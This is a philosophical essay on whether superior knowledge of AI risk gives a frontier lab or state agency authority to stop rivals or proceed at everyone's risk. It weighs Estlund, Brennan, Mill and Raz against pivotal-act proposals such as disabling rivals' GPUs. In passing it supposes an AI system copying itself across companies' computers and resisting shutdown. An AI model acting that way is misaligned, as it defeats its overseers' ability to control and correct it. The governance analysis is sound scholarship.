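# Does superior knowledge of AI risk give anyone authority over everyone else?

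## What the claim says and who makes it

A few companies, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. The people who work at these frontier laboratories know more than almost anyone outside them about what the models can do and how they go wrong. Some of those people, and some independent researchers, think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. Suppose one laboratory becomes convinced of this, and its researchers are right. Suppose it can also stop everyone else's AI development, say by disabling the computers on which its rivals train their models. Does its knowledge entitle it to do so?

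Political philosophers have long asked a form of this question, whether the wise should govern. David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), named government by those who know best "epistocracy", from *epistēmē*, the Greek word for knowledge. It rests on what Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), calls the epistocratic claim, that a person's or body's superior knowledge justifies its authority over others. Applied to AI, the claim would justify letting a company or a state agency make decisions about everyone's safety because it understands the danger better than other people do.

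### Four things that knowledge might earn

"Entitle" can mean several things. Knowledge might entitle the laboratory to be believed, to act, to be obeyed, or to use force against other people. An argument that establishes one of these entitlements is easy to mistake for an argument that establishes another.

Belief is the easiest thing for experts to win, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the officials took them at their word. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and the NSA issued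 a public warning sooner than the companies had expected. The laboratories' knowledge earned them a serious hearing but gave them no power over anyone, and the request to pause came from the state. Viehoff asks why respect for experts should ever require obeying them, when one could instead listen carefully or give them trophies.

Permission to act is also easy to grant when the act concerns only the actor's own affairs. Anthropic has a team that stress-tests each new version of its model, Claude, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. If that team found such a danger, the company could keep the model off the market without anyone else's permission. Permission is harder to grant when the act is done to someone else. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but the right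 to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent, as Estlund (2008) points out in *Democratic Authority*.

Claiming a right to be obeyed is a much larger claim. Political authority, in the sense both philosophers use, is the power to impose duties on people by telling them what to do. A state that levies a tax claims this power. On Viehoff's account the duty holds, at least in some cases, even when the order is a mistake, which separates authority from two things that resemble it. People have a duty not to murder whether or not a law forbids it, and they may comply with a bad law only because they fear the penalty. In both cases they act for a reason other than the law's command. The convinced laboratory might write to its rivals and order them to halt. If training really is about to cause a disaster, the rivals ought to stop, but their duty comes from the danger, and the letter only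 informs them of it. The laboratory would have authority only if a rival that carried on was doing wrong *because the laboratory had told it to stop*.

Coercion can be legitimate without authority. A bystander who wrestles the car keys from a drunk driver may be acting rightly, though the driver owes the bystander no obedience. Viehoff and Estlund both treat legitimate coercion and authority as distinct questions. Estlund reserves "legitimacy" for the moral permission to issue and enforce commands, and "authority" for the power to create duties. A laboratory that wrecked its rivals' hardware could therefore concede that nobody had a duty to obey it, but it would still have to show that the force was permissible. That would depend largely on how certain and how near the danger was, and on what else could have averted it.

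### The argument in three premises

Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three premises, which he calls tenets:

1. **Truth.** There are standards, independent of any decision procedure, by which some political decisions are better than others.
2. **Knowledge.** A relatively small number of people know those standards better than the rest.
3. **Authority.** Their better knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over others.

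The truth premise holds only that some policies really are unjust or foolish, whatever a vote decided about them. The knowledge premise holds only that some people judge these matters better than others. They need not be infallible, and everyone can still have an equal claim to respect. Estlund grants both premises but rejects the authority premise, calling the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), he reads Socrates as avoiding the conclusion differently, by accepting that the wise have a special claim to rule but denying that anyone was wise enough.

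The argument adapts easily to AI: there is a right answer about whether AI development should stop; the laboratory is better placed than others to know it; so the laboratory should decide. But Estlund's knowers know what *ought to be done*, all things considered. A laboratory most obviously has technical knowledge, such as how a model behaves and how fast the next one will improve. Estlund remarked in his 2003 essay that less would follow about practical authority if expertise were only technical, but for the sake of argument he assumed experts of both kinds. A laboratory cannot make that assumption about itself so easily. Estlund also assumed that the knowers would do what they thought best for everyone, which is harder to assume of a company with investors.

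Plato gave the claim its classic form. In the fifth book of *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates says that cities will have no rest from their evils until philosophers are kings, or kings acquire the spirit of philosophy. The sixth book illustrates why this has not happened with the story of a ship. Its master, usually taken to stand for the Athenian people, is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they are ready to kill anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the master, take over the ship and its stores, and call whoever is best at helping them get control a true navigator. They call a man without that talent useless, even if he is the only person aboard who could bring them to port.

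The image of a ship suits AI risk better than it suits most politics, because a ship can take only one course and whoever chooses it decides for every passenger.

Aristotle objected that even the best judge would usually judge better together with the next best, so one person's superior wisdom does not establish that they should rule alone. As Estlund recounts it, Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so far ahead of the others that consulting them would add nothing.

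More than two thousand years later, John Stuart Mill proposed a much milder epistocracy in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Nearly everyone would have a vote, and the better educated would have two or more. Because there was no national system of examinations, Mill used occupation as a rough test. A foreman or a banker might qualify after perhaps three years in the job, and university graduates might qualify too. He thought it "supremely odious" to award the extra votes for wealth. Other people had to be able to understand the grounds for the extra influence and see that they were just, and even the poorest person had to be able to earn it by passing an open examination. The voters who had it must never be able to outvote everyone else.

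Mill's argument applied only to joint concerns. He wrote that in a matter affecting one person alone, that person may follow his own opinion, even if his neighbour is much wiser. When a matter affects both and they disagree, one has to give way, and Mill saw no reason why the wiser person should be the one to do so. Catastrophic AI risk affects everyone, so this part of his reasoning applies to it. His remedy doesn't, because a laboratory that halted all the others on its own judgment would leave everyone else with no vote at all, which Mill said nobody willingly submits to. He held that the best position for any group was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason", because people whom no one can resist stop listening. A laboratory with the power to shut down its rivals would no longer need to persuade them.

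### Stopping others and going ahead

In AI, the claim is either "we know enough to stop others" or "we know enough to proceed at everyone's risk".

The idea of a pivotal act belongs to the first. The term means a single decisive action, usually imagined as the work of one actor, that ends the danger from uncontrolled AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, bases the case for one on a deadline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area. The chips it needs are widely available and the methods keep improving, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. If the leader holds back, somebody else will do it. He concludes that the first actor with a powerful and controllable system must use it to prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled one.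 His stock example is "burn all GPUs", meaning the processors on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. The passage covers what survival would require but does not address who would have the right to do it, and the word "must" makes that omission easy to miss.

Andrew Critch had argued against this line of thought two months earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely does nothing about the others, one of them will probably build it unsafely. But he denies that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that well before a laboratory has AGI, it will have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. He does not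 object to humanity having tools to disable runaway hardware in an emergency, but he does object to AI companies planning to use them, because a company known to have such a plan gives its rivals reason to fear it and to race. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed spreading the change of course over many people and institutions.

A reader commented on the first post that believers in pivotal acts commit no fallacy but simply doubt that governments will listen, and that calling something the United Nations' job doesn't help if the United Nations does not care. That seems to describe the disagreement correctly, and it means much of the dispute depends on predicting whether outsiders will respond to evidence. The encryption episode is one piece of evidence for Critch's side, because laboratories showed a government agency something alarming and the agency acted.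 However, the danger was far narrower than extinction, and VandeHei could not establish that every laboratory had paused.

Going ahead with AI development draws less attention because it looks like ordinary business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News in November 2025 that AI development "is an experiment", and that his company is trying to put bumpers or guardrails on it. He also said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that the company thinks about losing control of its models. At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety, and the people subject to the experiment had not agreed to take part.

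A laboratory that goes ahead with developing AI can settle the matter for everyone, since even people who think the risk far too high will bear it. The laboratory gives no orders, but it needs permission to impose that risk. A laboratory that stops its rivals needs permission to coerce them. Neither needs anyone's obedience, so an argument showing only that no one has a duty to obey AI experts would leave both free to carry on. If superior knowledge were enough by itself to give these permissions, one well-informed laboratory could be entitled to go ahead while another, equally well informed, was entitled to stop it.

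### A claim more often implied than made

Hardly anyone says outright that knowing about AI risk confers a right to rule. Critch wrote in 2022 that the leading laboratories did not seem to espouse pivotal acts, though he had met at least a dozen people who, when pressed, turned out to seriously support them. Amodei disavowed the idea most directly. On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked him, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). Three months later he said that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses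 deep discomfort*).

In the later interview, he also compared AI to a tsunami that is already visible on the horizon but that other people explain away as a trick of the light. Of Estlund's premises, he firmly accepts the one about knowledge and rejects the one about authority. There is no reason to doubt that he rejects it sincerely, but Anthropic still makes the decisions that its chief executive says a few companies should not be making.

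People usually make a more modest argument, that somebody has to decide and it had better be someone careful. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Gilad Abiri (2026) considers this argument as a defence of Anthropic, which sets the principles that govern Claude's behaviour and ranks itself first among those Claude should heed. Abiri replies that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority", however serious the labour.

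Scholars of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, treat rule by experts as an open option. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) compares epistocratic with democratic ways of choosing the values that AI systems should follow, and criticizes advocates of democracy for often failing to say whether they expect it to produce better results or value it for its own sake. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers rule by a superintelligent AI and applies Estlund's fallacy to that case too.

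States also make this claim, as the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude showed. In the encryption affair, the government and the laboratories kept their talks secret for months. VandeHei likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Because the public did not know there was a decision to make, no official had to argue that the NSA's knowledge gave it the right to decide for them.

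## Whether being right gives a right to rule

If the NSA or a laboratory had to make its case in public, the shortest version would be "we know what has to be done, so we should be the ones to decide". Estlund grants the premise and rejects only the conclusion. His objection therefore goes further than a complaint that laboratories are overconfident, because if it succeeds, it applies even to a laboratory whose every forecast is correct.

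### The missing premise

The argument from "I know best" to "I should rule" needs another premise, because knowing what should be done is different from having the right to make other people do it. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the premise that whoever actually knows best what should be done may make and enforce laws accordingly. If that were true, he argued, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether they were correct. And if Catholics were powerful enough, he added, only they would have to decide that. Caplan wanted economists to have more say, and Estlund replied that the argument was no better when made for economists.

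Substituting "AI safety researchers" doesn't improve the argument either, and the remark about power applies uncomfortably well to AI. A laboratory able to disable its rivals' computers would not need anyone to agree that it was right. It could act once it found its own reasoning sound, as a mistaken laboratory also would.

The premise that being right gives a right to rule could be true even if people might misuse it, so Estlund needs more than the risk of misuse to reject it. He relies on a judgment that most people share on reflection, that holding the true religion would not entitle believers to rule people who honestly doubt it. In *Democratic Authority*, he asks readers to suppose that their own religious view is the false one, which makes it harder for them to assume that they would be the rulers.

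It is tempting to say that AI is different because so much is at stake. But a believer who is right about eternal damnation is right about something worse than extinction. If that doesn't license coercion, the size of the stakes can't do so alone. A better contrast is that outsiders can check at least some claims about an AI system, whereas they can't check claims about damnation. That bears on who can reasonably object to the laboratory's claim, which is where Estlund looks for the answer. (Viehoff looks elsewhere, in whether obedience benefits the person who obeys.)

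### Which objections count

Estlund proposes that nobody has legitimate coercive power over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken. He arrives at this rule by rejecting two simpler ones.

Under the first simpler rule, every objection would count, so a racist could veto equal voting rights by objecting to them. Under the second, only true objections would count, which sounds like the rule for anyone who cares about truth. Estlund tests it with an argument for compulsory Bible study:

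1. Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance.
2. Public schools ought to teach truths of the utmost importance, with the force of the state behind them.
3. So public schools ought to teach Christianity, with the force of the state behind them.

The conclusion depends on the second premise as well as the first. The second premise is about what a state may enforce, and it could be false even if Christianity is true. So the objection may still carry weight even if the first premise is true and an atheist who denies it is mistaken. Someone who loves the truth should also want to know the truth about what a state may enforce.

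The argument that a laboratory may enforce a halt to AI development has the same structure. Its first premise is that a halt is of the utmost importance, and its second is that whoever knows such a thing may enforce it. All the evidence a laboratory could gather, from tests of its models to records of accidents, supports the first premise and is irrelevant to the second.

Under Estlund's test, both the standards for judging decisions and any ranking of people by how well they apply those standards must be beyond qualified objection. He calls such rankings "invidious comparisons" and doubts that any can pass. Anthropic's engineers undeniably know more about Claude than a senator does, but someone who is neither crazy nor vicious can still deny that they are better judges of whether the world should give up AI's benefits to avoid its dangers, or can think that a rival laboratory's engineers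 are better judges. Anthropic therefore fails the test, even if everyone who objects is wrong.

One weakness of the test is that Estlund never says exactly where qualified objections end. He openly assumes, without arguing for it, that people can reasonably reject a proposed expert in good government. With AI, the boundary may also move. If researchers showed in public that a system was copying itself from one company's computers to another's and resisting every attempt to stop it, denying the danger might no longer seem reasonable. But evidence that strong would probably move governments too, so the laboratory's claim would become hardest to dispute at about the time when nobody needed it to act alone. The harder cases are those where the evidence is secret or there is too little time to show it to anyone.

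The test also has a limited scope. Estlund applies it in full to legitimacy, the permission to enforce commands, but bases authority largely on a different idea, normative consent. The test therefore applies most directly to a laboratory that wants to force others to stop. It barely applies to a laboratory that goes ahead with a dangerous system, because that laboratory commands nobody. A worried researcher could fairly complain that this puts the whole burden of justification on the people who want to halt development. The complaint doesn't establish a right to rule, but it does mean that builders have to be judged by another principle, one about imposing risks.

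### What a group of experts may have in common

Estlund thinks Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes is the hardest case for him, because everyone keeps a vote under the plan and it would be perverse to deny that education helps people to govern. He accepts that a well-educated population would, other things being equal, rule itself more wisely. But he denies that everyone must therefore accept that a partly educated population would do better if its educated members had more votes. Those members may differ from everyone else in other ways, and these differences may do more harm than their education does good. He calls this the demographic objection.

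Mill's defenders could try to correct the sample. If university graduates are too often rich, white or male, the state could give the extra votes to a subset of graduates with the same mix of classes, races and sexes as the whole population. Estlund extends the correction to religion and sexual orientation, then imagines a doubter who suspects that the corrected group still contains too many racists, which may be impossible to check in practice. Another doubter has no particular trait in mind but suspects that the group is probably skewed in some way. Estlund's deliberately odd example is that highly educated people might turn out, for complicated reasons, to be more sexually frustrated than others and to govern like Puritans. Neither doubter has to be right. Given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others, he thinks that neither is crazy or vicious, and under his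 test that is enough to defeat the proposal.

Some doubts about AI experts are less speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Men outnumber women in AI research, and the pay at these companies is very high. Many early AI safety researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. A reasonable person could wonder whether such a group would notice all the ways a halt to AI development, or a boom in it, would affect a garment worker in Dhaka.

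These people's prior beliefs probably matter more than where they live. Someone who thinks building advanced AI is indefensible is unlikely to apply to a company that builds it, and someone who comes to think so on the job may resign. Someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy is unlikely to spend a career studying it. Laboratories therefore probably employ a disproportionate number of people who find the risk worth running, while independent safety researchers probably include a disproportionate number who were alarmed before they knew much about the subject. If so, people became experts partly because of their opinions about the danger, and their expertise is weaker evidence that those opinions are correct. Correcting the sample would be hard, because the same selection makes sceptics with ten years' experience in AI safety scarce.

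People who choose a field because they already think its subject is dangerous aren't necessarily biased. People become cancer doctors partly because they think cancer is dangerous, and they are right. But death records confirm the danger of cancer regardless of who becomes a cancer doctor, and no such records can exist for human extinction. The demographic objection therefore gives other people a reasonable ground for not accepting AI experts as rulers, though it gives no reason to think the experts are wrong.

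Members of a privileged group may also share a financial interest. In his 2003 essay, Estlund treats self-interest as one instance of the demographic objection. If the group had the same mix of interests as everyone else, its members' ordinary selfishness would not bias the result. Their selfishness does harm when the group's interests are unusual, as they are when its members own shares in an AI company.

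Udit Bhatia (2020), in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, argues that the people in power under such a system could exclude others over time without building new barriers, simply by leaving the old ones in place. When American legislators considered educational tests for voters after the abolition of slavery, critics pointed out that a state could keep freed people from voting by failing to educate them. A laboratory whose authority rested on knowing more than anyone else would be in a similar position. It would weaken its claim to authority each time it explained its findings well enough for outsiders to judge them, and it could preserve that claim simply by failing to publish.

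### Judging together

Aristotle's objection concerns only accuracy, not who can accept what. Suppose one person is the best judge in a city. Estlund points out that we can't justify letting her decide alone just by showing that she is better than each of the others, or even better than all the others put together. She would also have to be better than every group that includes her, and usually she won't be. If the best performer on a college entrance test could work through the questions with the next few, the group would score higher than she would alone, even though adding them lowers the average ability.

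Aristotle compared the judgment of the many to a dinner to which many people contribute, which can be better than one that a single person pays for. Thomas Mulligan (2015), in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, connects the comparison with a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has a 52 per cent chance of getting it right. In a large crowd, the share who get it right will be close to 52 per cent, and the larger the crowd, the less likely that share is to fall below half. Mulligan calculates that with more than 2,633 voters, the majority is more reliable than a single ruler who is right 98 per cent of the time.

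That result should not carry much weight here. It depends on the voters' errors being independent, and people who read the same news or research papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the average voter is right less than half the time, a larger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Estlund treats Aristotle's point as separate from the theorem, because it is about people who reason together and notice what the others missed. Aristotle's point applies well to AI. A laboratory may be the best judge of what its model can do, but whether to try to stop AI development worldwide also depends on how other countries would respond, whether a halt could be enforced, and who would suffer from it. Diplomats, intelligence analysts, economists and the people who would suffer all know things about those matters that machine-learning engineers don't.

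Aristotle thought it would be ridiculous for other people to claim to rule over someone far ahead of everyone else. This exception is hard for a laboratory to use, because it would have to be that far ahead on the whole decision, not just in understanding its own model. Several companies also build models of roughly similar ability, so each has well-informed colleagues elsewhere who could catch its mistakes.

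Estlund himself notes a weakness in this point. Experts could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves, getting the benefit of discussion without sharing power. Aristotle's argument therefore gives a laboratory a strong reason to consult widely before it acts, but no reason in principle to let the people it consulted overrule it.

### Whether majorities have a better title

Replying to Estlund in Cato Unbound, Caplan wrote that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory answer to "what makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was circular. If "reasonable" just means popular, the test is a roundabout way of endorsing democracy. If it means something more, much of the public fails the test, since Caplan regards the average American's economic views as "at least moderately crazy and vicious". He asked how wrong a majority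 could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to be the boss.

Caplan's earlier post, *The Bossy Majority*, argues that majorities boss people too, so a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff is mostly preventing the majority from bossing consumers. Estlund's reply, *On Bosses*, concedes that a majority is as much a boss as the panel would be. He thinks some bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not a good enough reason to boss people, whether it comes from an economist, the Pope or his own mother.

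Caplan is right that being more numerous gives a group a poor claim to rule, but it doesn't follow that knowing best gives it a good one. Estlund defends democracy as a procedure that does better than chance and that people with very different views can accept, so his case doesn't rest on the size of the majority. Caplan's question about how wrong a majority may be is harder to answer, and Estlund can't answer it precisely without defining "qualified".

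The tariff example is more useful to a laboratory than the general argument. A laboratory that shut down a reckless rival could say that it was not ruling anyone, only preventing the rival from endangering everyone else. That is a much better defence, but it no longer relies on superior knowledge. If anything justifies the force, it is the wrong that the rival is doing, and knowledge matters only because the laboratory has to be correct about that wrong. If building dangerous AI is the wrong that justifies force, a laboratory that also builds it has given others a reason to stop that laboratory too.

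Mulligan argues that Estlund's demographic objection to rule by the educated also applies to democracy. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government is sound only if it would not also rule out every other plausible form. Even if crowds have some wisdom, a reasonable person could suspect that voters share traits that cancel it out, and there is evidence for such traits. Caplan found that Americans tend to underestimate the benefits of markets, foreign trade and saving labour, and to be too pessimistic about the economy. If suspicion alone is enough to reject rule by the educated, a suspicion backed by this evidence should be enough to reject democracy.

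Estlund anticipated this problem. He says that people who lose one vote under majority rule may win the next, whereas unequal voting rights formally and permanently place some people under others. He argues that this extra subordination needs an extra justification, and that equal votes are the default where none is available. Mulligan answers that if coercion is what needs justifying, the natural default is no government. He adds that citizens already live under officials they can barely influence, such as the heads of federal agencies.

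Mulligan seems to have the stronger argument about suspicions that no evidence could answer. If experts can be excluded because they might share some unnamed flaw, no research could ever clear them, and it is odd to call an objection reasonable when nothing could count against it. But this does little to help an AI laboratory, because people who object to one can point to particular traits, such as its commercial interests and the way it recruits. And if nobody may coerce anybody by default, as Mulligan holds, a laboratory that wants to shut down its rivals has the same burden of justification as a state. Mulligan claims only to have defeated one argument against epistocracy, not to have shown that any epistocracy is justified.

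### What the experts get to choose from

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), agrees with Estlund that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority, but rejects his reason. He argues that Estlund's test does not block every kind of epistocratic argument and that Estlund overlooks some plausible kinds. Estlund's own view leaves room for unequal power. He is not sure that he would reject the greater voting power that representative democracy gives legislators and judges, or that of Rhode Islanders, who each have more weight in Congress than a New Yorker because their state is small. His test applies to inequalities defended by ranking citizens by wisdom, so unequal votes defended on other grounds can pass it.

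Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the options available may depend on who is choosing. Experts might pick the best option from a poor set, while less expert people pick a middling option from a good set and end up better off. In that case, the experts' superior judgment gives no reason to put them in charge, even if results are all that matter.

An AI laboratory acting alone can keep its model off the market, publish a warning, carry on, or, in the extreme case, sabotage its rivals. Governments acting together can license developers, inspect data centres, agree on limits by treaty and compensate people who lose by them. Even if governments use these powers clumsily, they may do better than a laboratory that makes the best use of its few options. An option can also become worse depending on who chooses it. An agreed halt might last, but the same halt imposed by one company could lead the others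 to hide their work. Critch similarly feared that rivals would race if they learned of a plan to disable them.

The argument works without a theory of which objections are qualified, but its conclusion is modest because it depends on whether governments in fact have better options. Sometimes they won't. If a dangerous system is already running on a laboratory's own computers, for example, the laboratory may be able to switch it off in seconds, which no parliament can do.

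### If governments misunderstand the danger

Jason Brennan tries to avoid Estlund's objection rather than refute it. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he replaces the premise that knowledge justifies authority with what he calls the anti-authority tenet. It holds that when people are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies *not* giving them authority over others. Caplan wrote in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that this was clearer and more convincing than his own answer to Estlund.

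Brennan imagines three juries that convict a defendant: one after paying no attention during the trial, one because of bizarre conspiracy theories, and one because the defendant is a Muslim. He argues that a defendant who knew this would have no duty to accept the verdict, and that the state would act unjustly in enforcing it, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Nor would it matter that the same jurors had judged all their other cases well. He concludes with a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to use force to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made by an incompetent or unreasonable body or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. He applies this principle to police officers, ministers and central bankers, and finally to voters, whom he would require to pass an examination.

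Whether a government that misunderstands the danger of AI keeps its authority depends largely on how it reached its view. Suppose it hears the laboratories out, consults other experts, and concludes that the danger is smaller than it really is. The government is wrong, but the competence principle concerns how people reach a decision, and they reached this one properly. It keeps its authority, because disagreeing with the laboratories is not in itself incompetence.

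A minister in another government might refuse to read the evidence because a friend has told him that AI is a glorified autocomplete, and then order a laboratory to hand over a system that its staff have good reason to think uncontrollable. On Brennan's principle, that order would have no authority. The laboratory would have no duty to obey it, and the state would be wrong to enforce it. This result is substantial because it could justify a refusal.

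The competence principle applies to one decision at a time, so a minister's ignorance about AI doesn't make laws against hacking and sabotage any less binding. It also applies only to decisions that a state imposes by force. A government that doesn't understand AI is at least as likely to do nothing as to issue a foolish order, and if it does nothing, there is no order to disobey. The principle therefore has little bearing on a government's neglect, even if that neglect is disgraceful.

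The laboratory gains no authority in either case. When a court throws out an incompetent jury's verdict, the best-informed person in the public gallery does not gain the right to pass sentence. Brennan says explicitly that his principle leaves open whether there should be bosses at all and what would justify making anyone a boss. If a government loses its authority over a decision about AI, the decision may belong to a court, a legislature, a later government or nobody. A laboratory that wants that authority has to justify its own claim to it, and Estlund's objection still applies to that claim.

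The competence principle can also count against the laboratory. If it stopped its rivals by force, it would be forcibly changing people's prospects, so it would have to be competent in everything the decision involved, including how armies and markets were likely to react. A laboratory that goes ahead with a risky system uses no force, but Brennan defends the principle partly on the ground that exposing people to undue risk is unjust. He compares an incompetent jury to a doctor who chooses a drug by consulting a witch doctor, and says that the doctor does wrong even if the drug turns out to be the right one. The same reasoning applies to a company that releases a system without adequate tests, even if nothing goes wrong. It provides part of a standard for builders as well as for people who want to stop them, which Estlund's test lacks.

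Another difficulty is deciding who may judge a government incompetent. The jurors in Brennan's example admit what they did, or there is other strong evidence of it, but ministers seldom make such admissions. A laboratory that has just lost an argument with a government is badly placed to judge whether officials considered its argument fairly.

Someone might still use Brennan's comparative argument. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that his voting examination would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters. He replies that democracy is even more unjust. He thinks an examination would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which also draws a line that reasonable people dispute, and he would choose the less unjust of two unjust systems. A laboratory could similarly argue that even if it has no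 real title to decide, an ignorant government has even less.

Critics doubt that the comparison succeeds even for voters. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* argues that Brennan has not shown current voters to be incompetent in the relevant way, and that his remedy has the same injustices he finds in democracy. The comparison is much weaker for laboratories, because the features that make Brennan's proposal mild are missing. Almost anyone could pass his examination with enough effort, but no amount of study would give members of the public a say in a laboratory's decisions. He would leave elections, courts and legislatures in place. And since he admits that nobody knows how well such examinations would work, he suggests trying them first in a single, fairly honest American state, such as New Hampshire, and extending them only if they succeed. A laboratory that halted AI development everywhere,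 or released a system it could not recall, would have no way to try this on a small scale first.

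## When obeying an expert helps the person who obeys

Estlund and Brennan both ask what could entitle someone to rule people who object. The strongest positive case for expert authority starts from how obedience benefits the person who obeys. Suppose a citizen wants to act rightly, and someone else judges the matter better than she does. She will act rightly more often by following that person's judgment than her own, so she has a reason of her own to obey. This is the service conception of authority, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends in *The Problem of Authority* and Viehoff adapts.

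Viehoff's version has three steps:

1. An expert, for a given person and a given question, is someone who judges that question more reliably than that person does.
2. People have reason to do what they morally ought to do as reliably as they can, within the limits of a decent life, and so to use any permissible means that helps.
3. Following a more reliable judge is such a means. A less reliable person therefore has reason to follow the expert's directives and to set aside her own competing assessment.

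This is obedience and not just taking advice because, in the last step, the person sets aside her own weighing of the reasons. Adriana Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board is supposed to have already weighed the members' reasons for and against. A member who accepts its authority replaces her own list of pros and cons with the ban instead of adding the ban to the list. If she reweighed the reasons each time, she would bring back the errors that obedience was meant to remove.

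In some choices, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. Viehoff mostly avoids such choices by considering only moral requirements. Placani thinks people sometimes can't compare the value of deciding for themselves with the value of getting the answer right, and the future of AI might be such a case. Still, few people would want to decide for themselves about extinction and get it wrong if someone else could reliably prevent the mistake.

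In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall (2011) objects that benefits of this sort are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A gardener who ignores a better gardener's instructions will grow worse tomatoes, but he doesn't wrong her. A company that ignored good advice and caused a disaster would wrong the victims, but not obviously the adviser. If Darwall is right, the service argument shows only that people would be wise to follow experts. Viehoff can leave this open, because he thinks the argument fails to justify expert rule even if benefits can create authority.

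### Telling the expert from the pretender

Obedience helps the citizen by making up for her weak judgment, which it can't do if obeying depends on that same judgment. She has to work out who the expert is and what the expert wants her to do. If she is as likely to get that wrong as the original question, she gains nothing. Viehoff therefore adds the identifiability condition, that people must be able to pick out the expert more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. The difference usually has to be large, because even a true expert makes mistakes.

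Some invented figures, which are not Viehoff's, illustrate this. On a yes-or-no question, a citizen using her own judgment is right 60 per cent of the time, a true expert 90 per cent and a pretender 40 per cent. If she follows the true expert with probability *p* and otherwise follows the pretender, her chance of being right is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which equals 0.4 + 0.5*p*. This is more than 0.6 only if *p* is more than 0.4, so obeying improves her chances even if she chooses between the two by tossing a coin. If her own judgment is right 75 per cent of the time, she must pick the true expert more than 70 per cent of the time to benefit, and a coin would pick the true expert only 50 per cent of the time.

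The first threshold is lower than Viehoff's condition suggests because this pretender is still right fairly often. If he were always wrong, the citizen, who is right 60 per cent of the time on her own, would have to pick the true expert more than two-thirds of the time to do better by obeying. With four pretenders who are each right as often as this one, and no way to tell them from the expert, she would pick the expert one time in five and be right only half the time, which is worse than thinking for herself.

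The better someone's own judgment is, the less they gain by obeying an expert. An engineer at a rival laboratory who is right 85 per cent of the time would have to pick the true expert more than 90 per cent of the time for obedience to help. He may also be better at recognising an expert, but on these figures the developers whom a laboratory alarmed about AI risk most wants to stop have the least reason to obey it.

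Viehoff considers how far an expert goes wrong as well as how often. One adviser's errors might each delay new medicines by a year, while another might make fewer errors, each of which risks extinction. Two citizens with the same evidence could rank these advisers differently because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

The condition concerns what people can find out, so laziness doesn't excuse a minister from a duty to obey experts he could easily have identified.

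### The same expert for everyone

Even if every citizen could find an expert worth obeying, that alone would not give anyone political authority. States settle who owns what, how the community defends itself and who looks after the poor, and these arrangements work only if most people act on the same decision. Viehoff's convergence condition therefore requires that most members of a community have reason to obey the same expert. If half have reason to obey one expert and half another, neither expert has political authority over the community.

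When experts compete, a citizen may be able to tell that a laboratory's researchers know more than she does and still have no reason to obey them, if she can tell just as easily that another group is better.

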